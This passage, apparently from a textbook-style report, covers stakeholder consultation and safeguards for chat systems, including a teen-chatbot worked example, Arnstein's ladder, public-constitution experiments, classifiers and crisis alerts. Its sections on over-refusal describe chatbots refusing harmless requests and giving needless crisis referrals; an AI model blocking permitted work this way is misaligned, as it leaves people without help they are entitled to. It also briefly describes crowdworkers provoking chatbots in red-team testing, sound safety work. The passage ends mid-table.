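Technical investigation examines how the system affects those values, or how a different design could. For example, the team might test whether a chat system can detect that a user may be suicidal without staff reading the conversation. If it can, the team has a new option to discuss with the people it interviewed.

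### A worked example: a chat product for teenagers

Suppose a developer wants to launch a version of its chat system for 13- to 17-year-olds. A first attempt at the list of stakeholders might look like this:

| Group | Direct or indirect | What is at stake | What the team could learn by asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers who use it | Direct | Help with schoolwork and worries, dependence, privacy from their parents | Whether they would stop confiding in it if it could alert an adult |
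| Parents who manage the account | Direct | Their child's safety, and their child's trust in them | What they would actually do after an alert at two in the morning |
| Children under 13 who get in anyway | Direct | Replies meant for older users | How they get round the age check |
| Teachers | Mostly indirect | Marking, and disputes over who wrote what | Which weeks of the school year would be worst for a launch |
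| Pupils who do not use it | Indirect | Competing with classmates who do, and false accusations of cheating | Whether they feel pressure to start |
| Friends and classmates of users | Indirect | Secrets and photographs that users share with the system | What they would not want it to keep |
| School counsellors and crisis lines | Indirect | The number of young people sent to them | How many more they could help |

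People can see a product differently when they imagine themselves in a different role. In a study of phone apps that let parents monitor teenagers, Czeskis and others asked participants to think first as the parent of a teenager with the app, then as the parent of a teenager whose friend's parent used it. A mother who wants to read her own son's chats may be less happy about his friend's parents reading what the friend typed about him.

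One of the hardest decisions is how the system should respond when a teenager writes about suicide. Value-sensitive design has a method for narrowing down the options, called value dams and flows. The team drops any option that even a small percentage of stakeholders strongly object to, and such an objection is called a dam. It then favours the remaining options that many people like, which are called flows. Projects have set the threshold for a dam at roughly 7% to 10%, but Friedman and colleagues say the right figure is an open question.

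Imagine that the team surveys 200 teenagers and 200 parents, and that these shares strongly object:

| Option | Teenagers | Parents | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents can read every chat | 45% | 5% | 25% |
| The system alerts a parent to signs of danger | 12% | 1% | 6.5% |
| The system alerts an adult the teenager has chosen | 4% | 5% | 4.5% |
| The system alerts nobody | 2% | 40% | 21% |

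With a threshold of 7%, the team keeps the option of alerting a parent if it counts everyone together, but drops it if it counts teenagers separately, because 12% of them object. The result therefore depends on how the team decides to group people before it counts. Surveys of this size are also imprecise. If 8% of 200 people object, the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 12% (the usual 95% margin is $1.96\sqrt{0.08 \times 0.92/200}$, or about 3.8 points).

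The rule has a more serious problem with very small groups. Some teenagers are in danger from the parent who would get the alert. If they make up 3% of users, a 7% threshold does not protect them, although they have the most to lose. The rule can also give a minority too much power. If 8% of parents strongly object to a system that answers a gay teenager's questions about sex, they could block those answers for everyone. The rule is useful for showing that a popular option has serious opponents, but the team also has to consider people's reasons to judge who is right.

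In this imaginary survey, only the alert to a chosen adult passes under both ways of counting. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI announced plans for a similar "trusted contact" feature for adults and said it was working closely with outside experts and doctors.

### How much power the people consulted have

A company can ask people what they think and still do as it likes. Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) sets out eight degrees of participation. Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for a US federal programme to improve poor neighbourhoods. The 1960s examples in this table are Arnstein's, apart from the general description of surveys and meetings. The chat-system equivalents are illustrations.

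| Rung | In the cities of the 1960s | For a chat system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Officials put residents on committees to win their support | A company sets up a panel so that it can mention it at the launch |
| 2. Therapy | A baby died after a hospital doctor sent it home, and officials invited the father to childcare sessions | A company answers complaints about dependence with tips on self-control |
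| 3. Informing | An official explains a playground plan in language few residents understand | Teachers get a guide after the launch |
| 4. Consultation | Officials hold surveys and neighbourhood meetings | Members of the public rank sample replies |
| 5. Placation | A few hand-picked residents join a board that can outvote them | Advisers meet regularly, and the company may reject their advice |
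| 6. Partnership | Philadelphia residents get five of 11 seats, and the city must settle disagreements with them before its plan goes forward | A company and a teachers' organisation must agree on the settings for schools |
| 7. Delegated power | New Haven residents get 11 of 21 seats; elsewhere, citizens may have a veto | A panel of young people can stop a feature for under-18s |
| 8. Citizen control | Residents run a programme with their own budget | A community runs its own system |

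Arnstein regarded manipulation and therapy as non-participation. She called informing, consultation and placation "tokenism" because officials could listen and then carry on as before. Only the top three rungs of her ladder gave citizens real power. On this view, participation without power is worse than useless because it lets officials claim that they considered every side.

Consultation can change a plan when officials are willing to listen. In Denver, planners thought residents needed consumer education because local shops overcharged them. The residents explained that the shops also gave credit and were often the only place nearby to cash a welfare cheque. Planners and residents agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

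Surveys often miss what people would want if they knew their options. Arnstein describes many surveys in which poor mothers said they most wanted small playgrounds. Most answered without knowing what else was possible, and might have ranked playgrounds lower if free health insurance had been on the list. AI companies have the same problem when they write the survey options themselves.

Arnstein also reports objections that giving citizens more power can fragment public services, cost more and let opportunists take over, and says they are "not to be taken lightly". The case for a partnership or a veto is probably stronger for people who can't avoid a chatbot, such as teachers who have to read what it writes for pupils, than for adults who can stop using it if they dislike it.

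### What AI companies have asked the public

Around the time of ChatGPT's launch, AI companies did little to identify and consult the people their systems would affect. Between September 2022 and January 2023, researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed nine people who worked at AI companies and three outside experts for *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023). They concluded that public participation in these companies was piecemeal and gave participants no power over decisions. When companies consulted outsiders, they generally chose experts. One practitioner remembered an instruction to "go back and get a different answer" from participants.

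The sample was small, and many interviewees were already interested in participation, so other teams may have been doing even less. Groves and colleagues also placed the methods interviewees knew of on Arnstein's ladder. They classed surveys as non-participation, which is harsher than Arnstein, who counted them as consultation. They classed citizens' juries, in which ordinary people discuss a question at length, as citizen power, which seems generous if the company can ignore the verdict. DeepMind had already taken part in a jury project on automated decisions, and Meta had worked on citizens' assemblies about climate misinformation.

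#### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, went further by training a model on rules from the public. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that an AI model uses to judge replies. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 US adults to propose principles and vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything offensive or irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

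They did not simply keep the most popular ones. Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. For each statement $s$, the researchers then multiplied together the estimated chances that a random member of each group $g$ would agree:

$$\text{score}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

If 95% of one group and 60% of the other agree, the score is 0.57. The cut-off turned out to be about 0.72, so that statement would fail, although 78% of people would support it if the groups were the same size. If both groups support a statement equally, it needs about 85% support in each to pass.

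*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as more democratic but also as a kind of majority rule. The rule is demanding because a large group cannot outvote a smaller one, but it protects only groups that the software identifies. If 5% of participants strongly object to a statement but their objection doesn't show up as a separate voting pattern, the statement can still pass easily. A value dam might catch a similar objection if the organisers counted the affected group separately.

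Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and mathematics tests. On contentious topics, it tended to recast the matter in positive terms rather than refuse. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely a model followed its principles, so they could not show that this model fully followed the ones the public had voted for.

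Some of their editing also limited what people could ask for. They removed the statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no way to do so. Assistants can now connect to email and other apps, so a new exercise would have to let people vote on that statement.

The participants had a good deal of influence within the experiment but no say over Anthropic's products. In March 2024 Anthropic said it had drawn on the research to add a principle about respect for disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. This was a real change, but Anthropic chose which principle to adopt, so the participants' role in the product was consultative.

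#### Meta and Google DeepMind

In 2023 Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a "community forum", a longer discussion in which about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered how AI chatbots should behave. For STELA, a project published in 2024, Google DeepMind researchers held discussions with groups that AI developers in the United States have often overlooked, rather than sampling the whole public, and turned what they heard into rules for a chat model. This approach makes a small group's views less likely to be lost in an average. Both exercises belong on the consultation rung, since participants gave advice but the company made the decisions.

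#### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI's rules for its models are in a document called the Model Spec. Some changes to the February 2025 version drew on pilot studies with around 1,000 people, according to *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). In a larger effort that August, *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each read five to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible replies to each request and explained their choices. An AI model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time.

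That figure is hard to interpret. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, random rankings would score 50%. The model doing the ranking had also been trained on human preferences, so, as OpenAI acknowledges, it may sometimes have agreed with people because of that training rather than the Model Spec. OpenAI had also chosen the requests in advance, so participants could not raise a subject it hadn't thought of, much like the mothers who were never told about health insurance.

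Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI changed its guidelines on political content, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). Participants also supported erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI put that off. It did not check with participants that its proposed changes matched what they had meant.

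### The advisers who opposed adult mode

On 14 October 2025 OpenAI introduced a group of researchers and clinicians in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). It had already consulted some of them about parental controls. They helped it decide which controls to build first, and their comments changed the tone of the messages that tell parents a teenager may be in distress. The group's role was to advise, and OpenAI wrote that it remained responsible for its own decisions.

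Hours later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Altman defended the decision against criticism, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*.

All eight council members reportedly opposed the plan. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to use the adult mode, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. One said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". At one point, OpenAI's age-detection system mistook about 12% of minors for adults. The Decoder puts the number of under-age weekly users at about 100 million, so that error rate could have given around 12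 million of them access.

Engadget and The Decoder both relied on *The Wall Street Journal*, so they don't confirm each other. But according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), the *Financial Times* also reported opposition from advisers, staff and investors. It seems safe to say that the advisers objected, though only one newspaper reported that they were unanimous.

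It is less clear how much difference they made. When OpenAI postponed the launch in early March 2026, a spokesperson said the company wanted to work on things that mattered to more users and still believed in "treating adults like adults", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*. Later that month, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. The company now wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). The council had had similar concerns. But investors had also objected, and the age check was not working well enough, so the plan might have failed even without the council.

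OpenAI's council counts as placation on Arnstein's ladder, because OpenAI chose the members and could overrule them. The ladder fits a little awkwardly, though, because Arnstein was writing about poor residents with little power, and the council's members are professionals, some at leading universities.

#### Experts and the people affected

The survey participants and the council disagreed about erotica, and both had gaps in what they knew. OpenAI noted that participants had judged replies in isolation, without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance. The council could weigh those risks, but its members did not represent the lonely adults and curious 15-year-olds they were discussing.

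Experts and affected people contribute different things. A psychiatrist who has treated hundreds of suicidal teenagers knows warning signs that a teenager may not recognise, and can judge how a badly worded reply might do harm. But even the more than 170 mental health experts who have worked with OpenAI would have to ask the teenager whether she would keep talking to a system that might tell her mother.

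A survey of the public therefore can't replace expert advice, and neither can replace asking the people affected. Friedman and colleagues recommend that an advocate speak for people who can't easily speak for themselves. A young child may need an advocate, but most 16-year-olds can explain what they think of sending their parents an alert.

### Objections to consulting before release

ChatGPT affects too many people, including many who never use it, for OpenAI to consult them all. Practitioners told Groves and colleagues that public participation was particularly hard for general-purpose systems. One had brought members of the public together to discuss the benefits and harms of AI models in general and found that the discussion lacked focus.

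An open-ended system still has particular features and some predictable uses. The practitioners got much clearer answers when they asked about a specific product. OpenAI could have asked teachers about homework, rather than asking everyone about AI in general. Specific questions don't help with uses that nobody predicts. As one practitioner pointed out, someone who posted a picture online in 2007 could not have known that it would help train a model more than a decade later.

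Even when a company knows whom to ask, the people who take part may not represent the rest. A 1968 government study of the neighbourhood programme found that participating residents tended to be upwardly mobile and working-class, and were unlikely to reflect the views of the unemployed or the young. The AI exercises also have gaps. Huang and colleagues matched their sample to the US population by age, gender, income and region, but could not match it by race. They also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, many of whom might be affected without using it. OpenAI's participants had to be able to read English.

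No panel will represent everyone, but a company's own staff are no more representative. A company can reduce the problem by talking to several groups separately and publishing their disagreements instead of averaging their views. It can also work with organisations such as teachers' unions, whose leaders answer to their members. Arnstein found that partnerships worked best when residents had accountable leaders and enough money to pay them and hire their own technical advisers. Paying for advisers matters even more with AI, because without them participants have to rely on the company to explain its product.

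Consultation also takes time and can reveal a company's plans. Practitioners told Groves and colleagues that it was expensive, that few of their coworkers had the skills for it, and that publishing their methods might give away valuable information. But consultation need not take years. When Philadelphia asked community leaders to endorse an application of more than 400 pages, the leaders threatened to protest unless they got a couple of weeks to review it. They rewrote the section on citizen participation, and the city submitted their version word for word.

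A company can also ask about a situation without revealing a product. In 2022 OpenAI could have asked teachers what they would do if any pupil could get a passable essay in seconds. It was already offering access to InstructGPT, a close relative of ChatGPT, so competitors would have learned very little from the question. Secrecy is harder to avoid with a new feature. Participants can sign confidentiality agreements, but then they can't discuss the plan with the people they are supposed to represent. If a rival is about to launch, even a two-week delay may hurt the company, which has to weigh that against the harm the consultation might prevent.

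Critics also worry that companies will consult people only to appear responsible, which they call "participation-washing". One practitioner told Groves and colleagues that a company could talk to a few Black people, hear that they thought a product was fine, and then declare itself fair. A company can make this harder by writing down in advance which answers would change its plans. Afterwards it can publish whom it consulted, what they advised, and which advice it rejected and why.

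OpenAI's 2025 survey does fairly well by this standard. The company released the data, acknowledged that it had rejected some proposals, and listed the method's weaknesses, including doubts about whether such an automated process was legitimate. OpenAI's handling of the council was worse, because the public learned from a newspaper that its members had opposed adult mode. OpenAI could have let them publish their advice without giving them a veto.

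## Choosing safeguards and weighing what they cost

Once a developer knows whom a chat system will affect and what those people fear from it, the developer has to choose safeguards. Each safeguard lets some harm through and hinders some people who are doing nothing wrong. These two errors often affect different people, so reducing one can shift the burden from one group to another.

The trade-off is easiest to see with a classifier. It gives each message a probability $p$ of being dangerous, and the developer picks a threshold above which the system steps in. If missing a dangerous message costs $C_m$ and interrupting a harmless one costs $C_h$, stepping in is better whenever

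$$p > \frac{C_h}{C_h + C_m}$$

A developer that considers missing a harmful message 99 times as bad as needlessly interrupting a harmless one should set the classifier's threshold at a 1% probability of harm. Of the messages that just cross it, 99 in 100 will be harmless. This assumes that the classifier's probabilities are accurate. Somebody also has to judge how bad each error is, and a bereaved parent and a crime novelist would probably judge very differently.

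### Age checks and account rules

ChatGPT's terms require users to be at least 13 and to have a parent's permission if they are under 18. The sign-up process doesn't verify that permission, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). (The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families.) OpenAI also forbids using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

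Rules like these allow a company to close the account of someone who makes threats, but a suicidal person is unlikely to check the rules first. If a company doesn't enforce a rule, it mostly serves to move blame to the user. OpenAI cited both rules in response to a lawsuit over a teenage boy's death, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI defends ChatGPT amid lawsuits over mental health harms*.

Besides the age people give, OpenAI uses a model's estimate of whether they are under 18, based on signals such as the topics they discuss and the times of day they use ChatGPT. OpenAI has promised to apply the under-18 settings when in doubt, according to Tech Policy Press' *Teen safety is the price of admission for OpenAI and its peers*. An adult misclassified as under 18 can have those settings removed by verifying their age with an outside company.

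Even so, some teenagers get through. According to reports on the adult-mode dispute, the system at one point mistook about 12% of minors for adults. Zhu's *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls* also found gaps in the age checks and delays before controls took effect.

OpenAI could catch more teenagers by lowering the threshold, but it would also mistake more adults for minors. If it mistook 5% of the roughly 1.1 billion adults who use ChatGPT each week, 55 million of them would have to verify their age or accept a version meant for teenagers. Having to verify their age is a real loss of privacy for someone who uses ChatGPT to talk about an illness or an affair. The model also has to analyse every user's habits to find the minors.

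### Input classifiers

Input classifiers are good at catching open abuse and plainly dangerous requests, but they often miss messages that are harmful only in context.

*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* by Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) found that a classifier with a canned reply worked better than other safeguards. The Facebook researchers started with BlenderBot, then one of the most engaging research chatbots. They paid crowdworkers to provoke chatbots into offensive replies and set aside 180 of the conversations as a test. Three people judged each system's reply to each conversation.

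| Method | What the researchers did | Acceptable replies |
|---|---|---|
| No added safeguard | Used BlenderBot as it was | 55.0% |
| Neutral wording | Trained the model to use fewer gendered words | 55.6% |
| Calm tone | Trained a smaller model to reply calmly | 60.0%, against 62.2% without the calm tone |
| Safety training | Trained the model to change the subject after something offensive | 68.3% to 78.3% |
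| Topic classifier | Changed the subject when politics, religion, drugs, medicine or sex came up | 73.3% |
| Offence classifier | Changed the subject if the message or the draft reply looked offensive | 87.2% |
| Improved offence classifier | Also trained the classifier on conversations in which people provoked chatbots | 94.4% |
| Improved offence classifier and topic classifier | Used both | 96.6% |

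Blocking listed words barely helped, because the model could still write an offensive reply out of harmless words. Cleaning the training text worked better. In a smaller model, it cut the share of replies flagged by a separate classifier from 15.9% to 5.8%.

Adding the topic classifier to the improved offence classifier helped in only about four more conversations out of 180, and it made the chatbot more annoying. In ordinary chat, the system changed the subject in 0.3% of replies without the topic classifier and in 4.8% with it.

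The stock reply suggested one of 1,087 harmless topics at random. In one training example, the reply to a user who hates everyone is an offer to talk about Party City, a chain of party-supply shops. That may suit someone who is trying to cause trouble, but it would be a terrible reply to someone in despair. Xu and colleagues did not try to handle users who talked about harming themselves.

#### Whom filters wrongly flag

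A classifier learns what is offensive from examples that people have labelled, so it can also learn those people's prejudices. A 2019 study by Sap and others, cited by Xu and colleagues, found that widely used hate-speech datasets associated features of African American English with toxicity. Classifiers trained on such data were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive.

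The names of groups can cause a similar problem. If the word "gay" appears mostly in insults in the training examples, a classifier may treat the word itself as a warning sign. It could then block a teenager who writes that he is gay and hasn't told his parents. In 2018, Dixon and others tried to reduce this bias by balancing the training examples.

These errors can spread to the chat model if a developer uses the same classifier to clean its training text. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues removed all of an author's posts if the classifier flagged more than 12% of them, which left 30% of the text. If the classifier mistakes a dialect for abuse, a rule like this will remove all the posts of many people who write in it, and the chat model will learn less about how they talk.

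Newer classifiers may be fairer. A developer can find out by running its classifier on harmless messages in several dialects and comparing how many it flags in each.

#### The people who label harmful text

People have to read harmful text to train a classifier to recognize it. Xu and colleagues collected 78,874 messages for this purpose, about 40% of them offensive, and had three more workers check the labels. People who do this work full-time may spend all day reading descriptions of abuse.

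In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* magazine that a contractor called Sama had paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to label passages about sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI. Several said that the work had scarred them mentally. The labelling made the chatbot less abusive for users, but much of the burden fell on workers who had little say in the matter.

A developer can pay workers more, limit their hours, provide counselling and let them refuse certain kinds of material. It can also use AI for some of the work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes using other models to write many of the hostile messages in the company's tests. But if no person checks the labels, nobody will notice when the classifier learns to classify material wrongly.

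### Trained behaviour and the system prompt

If the input classifier lets a message through, the model's training and system prompt shape the answer. These safeguards can handle more complicated cases because the model reads the whole conversation and can do more than allow or block. For example, it can describe the warning signs of an overdose while declining to recommend a dose.

Developers now publish system cards, which report a model's test results, limits and safeguards. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI measured how often replies followed its safety policies. A model could get a perfect score by refusing everything, so OpenAI also tested whether Astra helped with legitimate requests on sensitive subjects. Astra did better than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on the two measures combined. OpenAI ran the tests without the surrounding filters and chose cases that earlier models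 had handled badly, so the scores don't show how often Astra fails in ordinary use.

OpenAI also has a safeguard called "safety context", which combines warning signs from a user's separate conversations. It could catch a danger that builds up over several days, but the company has to track the user's distress from one chat to the next, which some people would find intrusive.

#### Over-refusal

Over-refusal means declining a harmless or useful request because it resembles a harmful one. Developers have made it rare in their own tests. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reported that Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of harmless requests. At that rate, someone who made ten such requests a day would be refused about once every four months.

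Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's tests. The refused requests were mostly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, so a charity worker who helps trafficked people may be refused far more often than the average suggests.

It is hard to reduce unnecessary refusals without increasing undesirable replies to harmful requests, and vice versa. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests but gave undesirable replies to harmful ones somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Claude Opus 5 also very rarely refused harmless requests, but Anthropic considered some of its replies about harm reduction, such as how to make drug use less dangerous, too long and detailed.

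When Anthropic found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some ways at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm, it largely dealt with the problem by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its website. People who use either model through another company's product won't get this fix unless that company adds it to its own system prompt.

#### Protecting adults from themselves

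Over-refusal is a mistake by the developer's own standards, whereas paternalism is a deliberate decision to restrict adults for their own good. Many adults resent it. When OpenAI introduced parental controls in 2025, users demanded to be treated as adults, according to *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls while users rage, "Treat us like adults"*. Quartz reported that Sam Altman has also emphasised freedom for adult users.

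A novelist should be able to write about a murder, and a widower should be able to talk about his grief without getting a helpline number in every reply. The case for stepping in is stronger when someone is in a manic episode and may later wish that the system had slowed them down. A developer often can't tell these people apart, but it can still prefer measures that leave the decision to the user, such as showing a helpline number, which takes a second to ignore, rather than ending the conversation.

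### Output classifiers

An output classifier checks the draft reply, so it can catch harm that the user's message gave no sign of, such as an insult in reply to a greeting. It can't account for facts that the user left out, so a confident answer based on an incomplete medical history may pass. Running a second model on every reply also costs money and uses computing power.

A modern system may pass a flagged request to another model instead of returning a canned message. Claude Fable 5 has classifiers for biology, cyberattacks and the development of advanced AI models. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, when a classifier fires, the system notifies the user and switches to an older model, Opus 4.8. A biologist with a legitimate question still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

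### Crisis referral

When a user is in danger, the system can name a helpline, suggest seeing a doctor or encourage them to talk to someone they trust. This works best when people say plainly what is wrong. Common Sense Media (2025), working with a Stanford laboratory, found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had become better at responding to explicit talk of suicide but consistently missed signs of other mental health conditions.

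Referring everyone to a crisis resource is not a solution. In its 2026 tests, the Youth AI Safety Institute sent ChatGPT 30 messages about ADHD. Its experts judged that none of them called for a crisis resource, but ChatGPT provided one in response to 27 of them. A teenager who keeps getting needless referrals may stop reading them, and helpline staff have to answer the extra calls.

### Alerts to parents and human review

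A parent can link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's and receive alerts, but not the chats themselves, if OpenAI's systems detect serious distress. The alerts are on by default once the accounts are linked, according to Better Internet for Kids (2026). OpenAI has since extended the alerts to cases where it deactivates a linked account over violent threats, as it announced in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI*.

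Alerts can bring in somebody who knows the teenager and can sit with them, which a helpline number can't do. But they don't help teenagers whose parents haven't linked an account. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, the Youth AI Safety Institute argued that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand them or don't use them.

Human reviewers can prevent some false alarms, but they take time and have to read very private conversations. Suppose 10 million teenagers have linked accounts and a classifier flags 1% of them each week. If each case takes ten minutes to review, the company would need about 420 full-time reviewers. A critic quoted in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* doubted that OpenAI had hired enough people to review every troubling chat thoroughly. When Common Sense Media tested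 the alerts in November 2025, some never came, and the rest took 24 hours to more than 48 hours to arrive.

### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI brought many of these safeguards together for users aged 13 to 17. In OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company promised:

- Anyone who gave an age from 13 to 17, or whom the system judged to be under 18, would get the teen version automatically.
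- Reminders would steer pupils who wanted quick homework answers to Study Mode, which guides them through the steps. Parents could set Study Hours, when this mode would be on by default.
- Parents with linked accounts would also get alerts about eating disorders.
- ChatGPT would encourage breaks. It should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it had feelings.

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts just before the launch and again afterwards with the same messages, sending more than 4,000 in all. On 7 October it gave ChatGPT its worst rating for under-18s, "unacceptable risk", and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off the chatbot.

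Some safeguards worked. ChatGPT refused sexual and romantic role-play and generally gave no instructions for suicide or self-harm. Clinicians considered much of its advice sound. But it became less likely to name a helpline. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental health messages called for a crisis resource, and ChatGPT's replies to those messages changed as follows:

| Content of the reply | Before launch | After launch |
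|---|---|---|
| Names a crisis helpline | 33% | 23% |
| Refers the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gives any helpline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Suggests a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Names a helpline (suicide and self-harm only) | 88% | 77% |
| Names a helpline (depression only) | 63% | 3% |
| Names a helpline (substance use only) | 4% | 58% |

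The widely reported finding that ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of warranted referrals comes from the 74% figure. The institute did not count a trusted adult as a resource, but 94% of replies suggested a trusted adult, so at most 6% gave the teenager nobody to turn to. That is less alarming than the headline, though a teenager who is afraid of the adults at home may need the helpline.

ChatGPT also asked fewer questions. Before the launch, 28% of its replies to these messages ended with a question, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger, compared with 2% afterwards.

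The teen version may not have caused these changes. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, during the second round of tests, and the institute acknowledges that it can't separate the effects of the new model and the new settings. OpenAI reported that Astra did better than its predecessor in all six of the company's own tests for under-18s, including one on self-harm. Both results could be right, because OpenAI tested whether replies met its standards for teenagers, while the institute counted the resources those replies offered.

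#### The dispute over alerts and age prediction

To test the alerts, the institute created more than a dozen new accounts and linked them to parent accounts. Testers posed as four teenagers in crisis and wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for anywhere from under five minutes to an hour. The parent accounts received no alerts from these tests. Accounts that the institute had used for weeks of such tests produced four alerts in total, one of which arrived three days after the first serious message.

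OpenAI replied that most of this testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). It told the institute that the controls become fully active about three hours after accounts are linked. Some of the test accounts had been linked for longer than that and still produced no alert, so the delay can't explain every failure. But the institute doesn't say how many of these accounts there were, and a handful would be weak evidence. OpenAI added the delay to its help page only after reviewing the institute's draft, so until then parents had no easy way to know about it.

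Testers also registered accounts as 19-year-olds and wrote like younger teenagers for seven days. ChatGPT's replies sometimes mentioned that the user was 13, but the accounts never switched to the teen version. OpenAI told Fried (*Not safe for kids*, 2026) that its system needs several signals and can take up to two weeks, with some extra protection in the meantime. A seven-day test can't show that the system would still have failed after two weeks, but that is a long time to leave a child on an adult account after they have given their age.

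OpenAI also told Fried that its larger-scale data showed more helpline information reaching under-18s during the period. ChatGPT could have become better at spotting teenagers in danger, or more teenagers could have been talking about their problems or getting needless referrals. The institute notes that OpenAI has not published safety data for each feature, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

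Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, ABC News reported. It and OpenAI had also jointly backed its proposal for child-safety rules in California. Despite these ties, its review was not lenient.

The evidence supports fixing the alerts and crisis referrals urgently, but it is less clear that OpenAI should shut teenagers out. Many would probably end up on adult accounts, which have fewer protections, and the institute's own results suggest that OpenAI would be slow to notice.

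### What makes a safeguard clear

In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said parents would take the launch of ChatGPT for Teens to mean that the chatbot would tell them if their child was in trouble. OpenAI had promised alerts only in "limited high-risk situations". To judge such a promise, a parent needs a published rule for when alerts are sent, a stated scope, a measured failure rate and someone responsible.

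A published rule lets outsiders check whether a system follows it. OpenAI's rules for under-18s forbid ChatGPT from implying that it has feelings, so testers could point to replies in which it named a favourite colour and told a user whose friends were worried, "You don't have to stop talking to me." The rule for alerts is much vaguer. When Engadget asked which conversations about eating disorders would trigger an alert, OpenAI said only that signs of possible "serious self-harm" could trigger one.

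Users also need to know when a safeguard has affected them, because otherwise they can't report that it was triggered by mistake. Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Fable 5 that it would make the model less effective at helping people develop advanced AI models, without telling them when it did so. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* pointed out that this disclosure was in a 319-page document. After protests, Anthropic made the safeguard visible within 48 hours.

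The scope should cover who gets the protection and when it starts. The alerts apply only to linked accounts, after about three hours. The eating-disorder alerts didn't begin until 10 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI announced them, and the institute found no message telling parents when they had started.

A failure rate should cover both missed emergencies and needless alerts. A company could take 1,000 conversations that psychiatrists considered urgent and publish how many led to an alert within an hour, along with how many alerts were needless. Parents could then judge how much to rely on the alerts, and the company would have figures to improve.

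Someone also has to be responsible for the result. If an alert never reaches a parent, the fault could lie with the classifier, a reviewer, the account link or the age estimate, and each team could blame another. A company can avoid this by putting one person in charge of the whole process, with the power to change it or switch it off, and by telling parents where to report a failure.

A safeguard can be weak even when it is clearly described. OpenAI's help page accurately describes Study Hours as the times when new chats start in Study Mode. Teenagers can leave Study Mode during those hours, which OpenAI says is intentional. A parent who reads the description carefully can decide whether the safeguard is enough or whether to keep the laptop where an adult can supervise its use.

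## Testing before release and reading the results at scale

After choosing its safeguards, a developer still has to find out how often they fail, preferably before release. Testers can send the system a fixed list of messages, ask people to rate its replies, have another model play the user, try to break it, or let a small group use it. Each method measures something different, and the results are easy to misread when applied to hundreds of millions of users.

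### Automatic test sets

The cheapest method is to send a fixed list of messages and have software judge the replies. Dinan and colleagues published an early set of this kind with their release framework. They called these checks "unit tests", after the quick tests programmers run on small pieces of software. To look for the instigator effect, they gave five chatbots 180 inputs in each of four settings. Three tools then checked every reply: a list of offensive words, a classifier trained on dialogue, and Perspective, a service that scores text for toxicity. This table gives the percentage of replies that at least one tool flagged:

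| Chatbot | Friendly chat | Twitter posts | Abusive messages | Attempts to provoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
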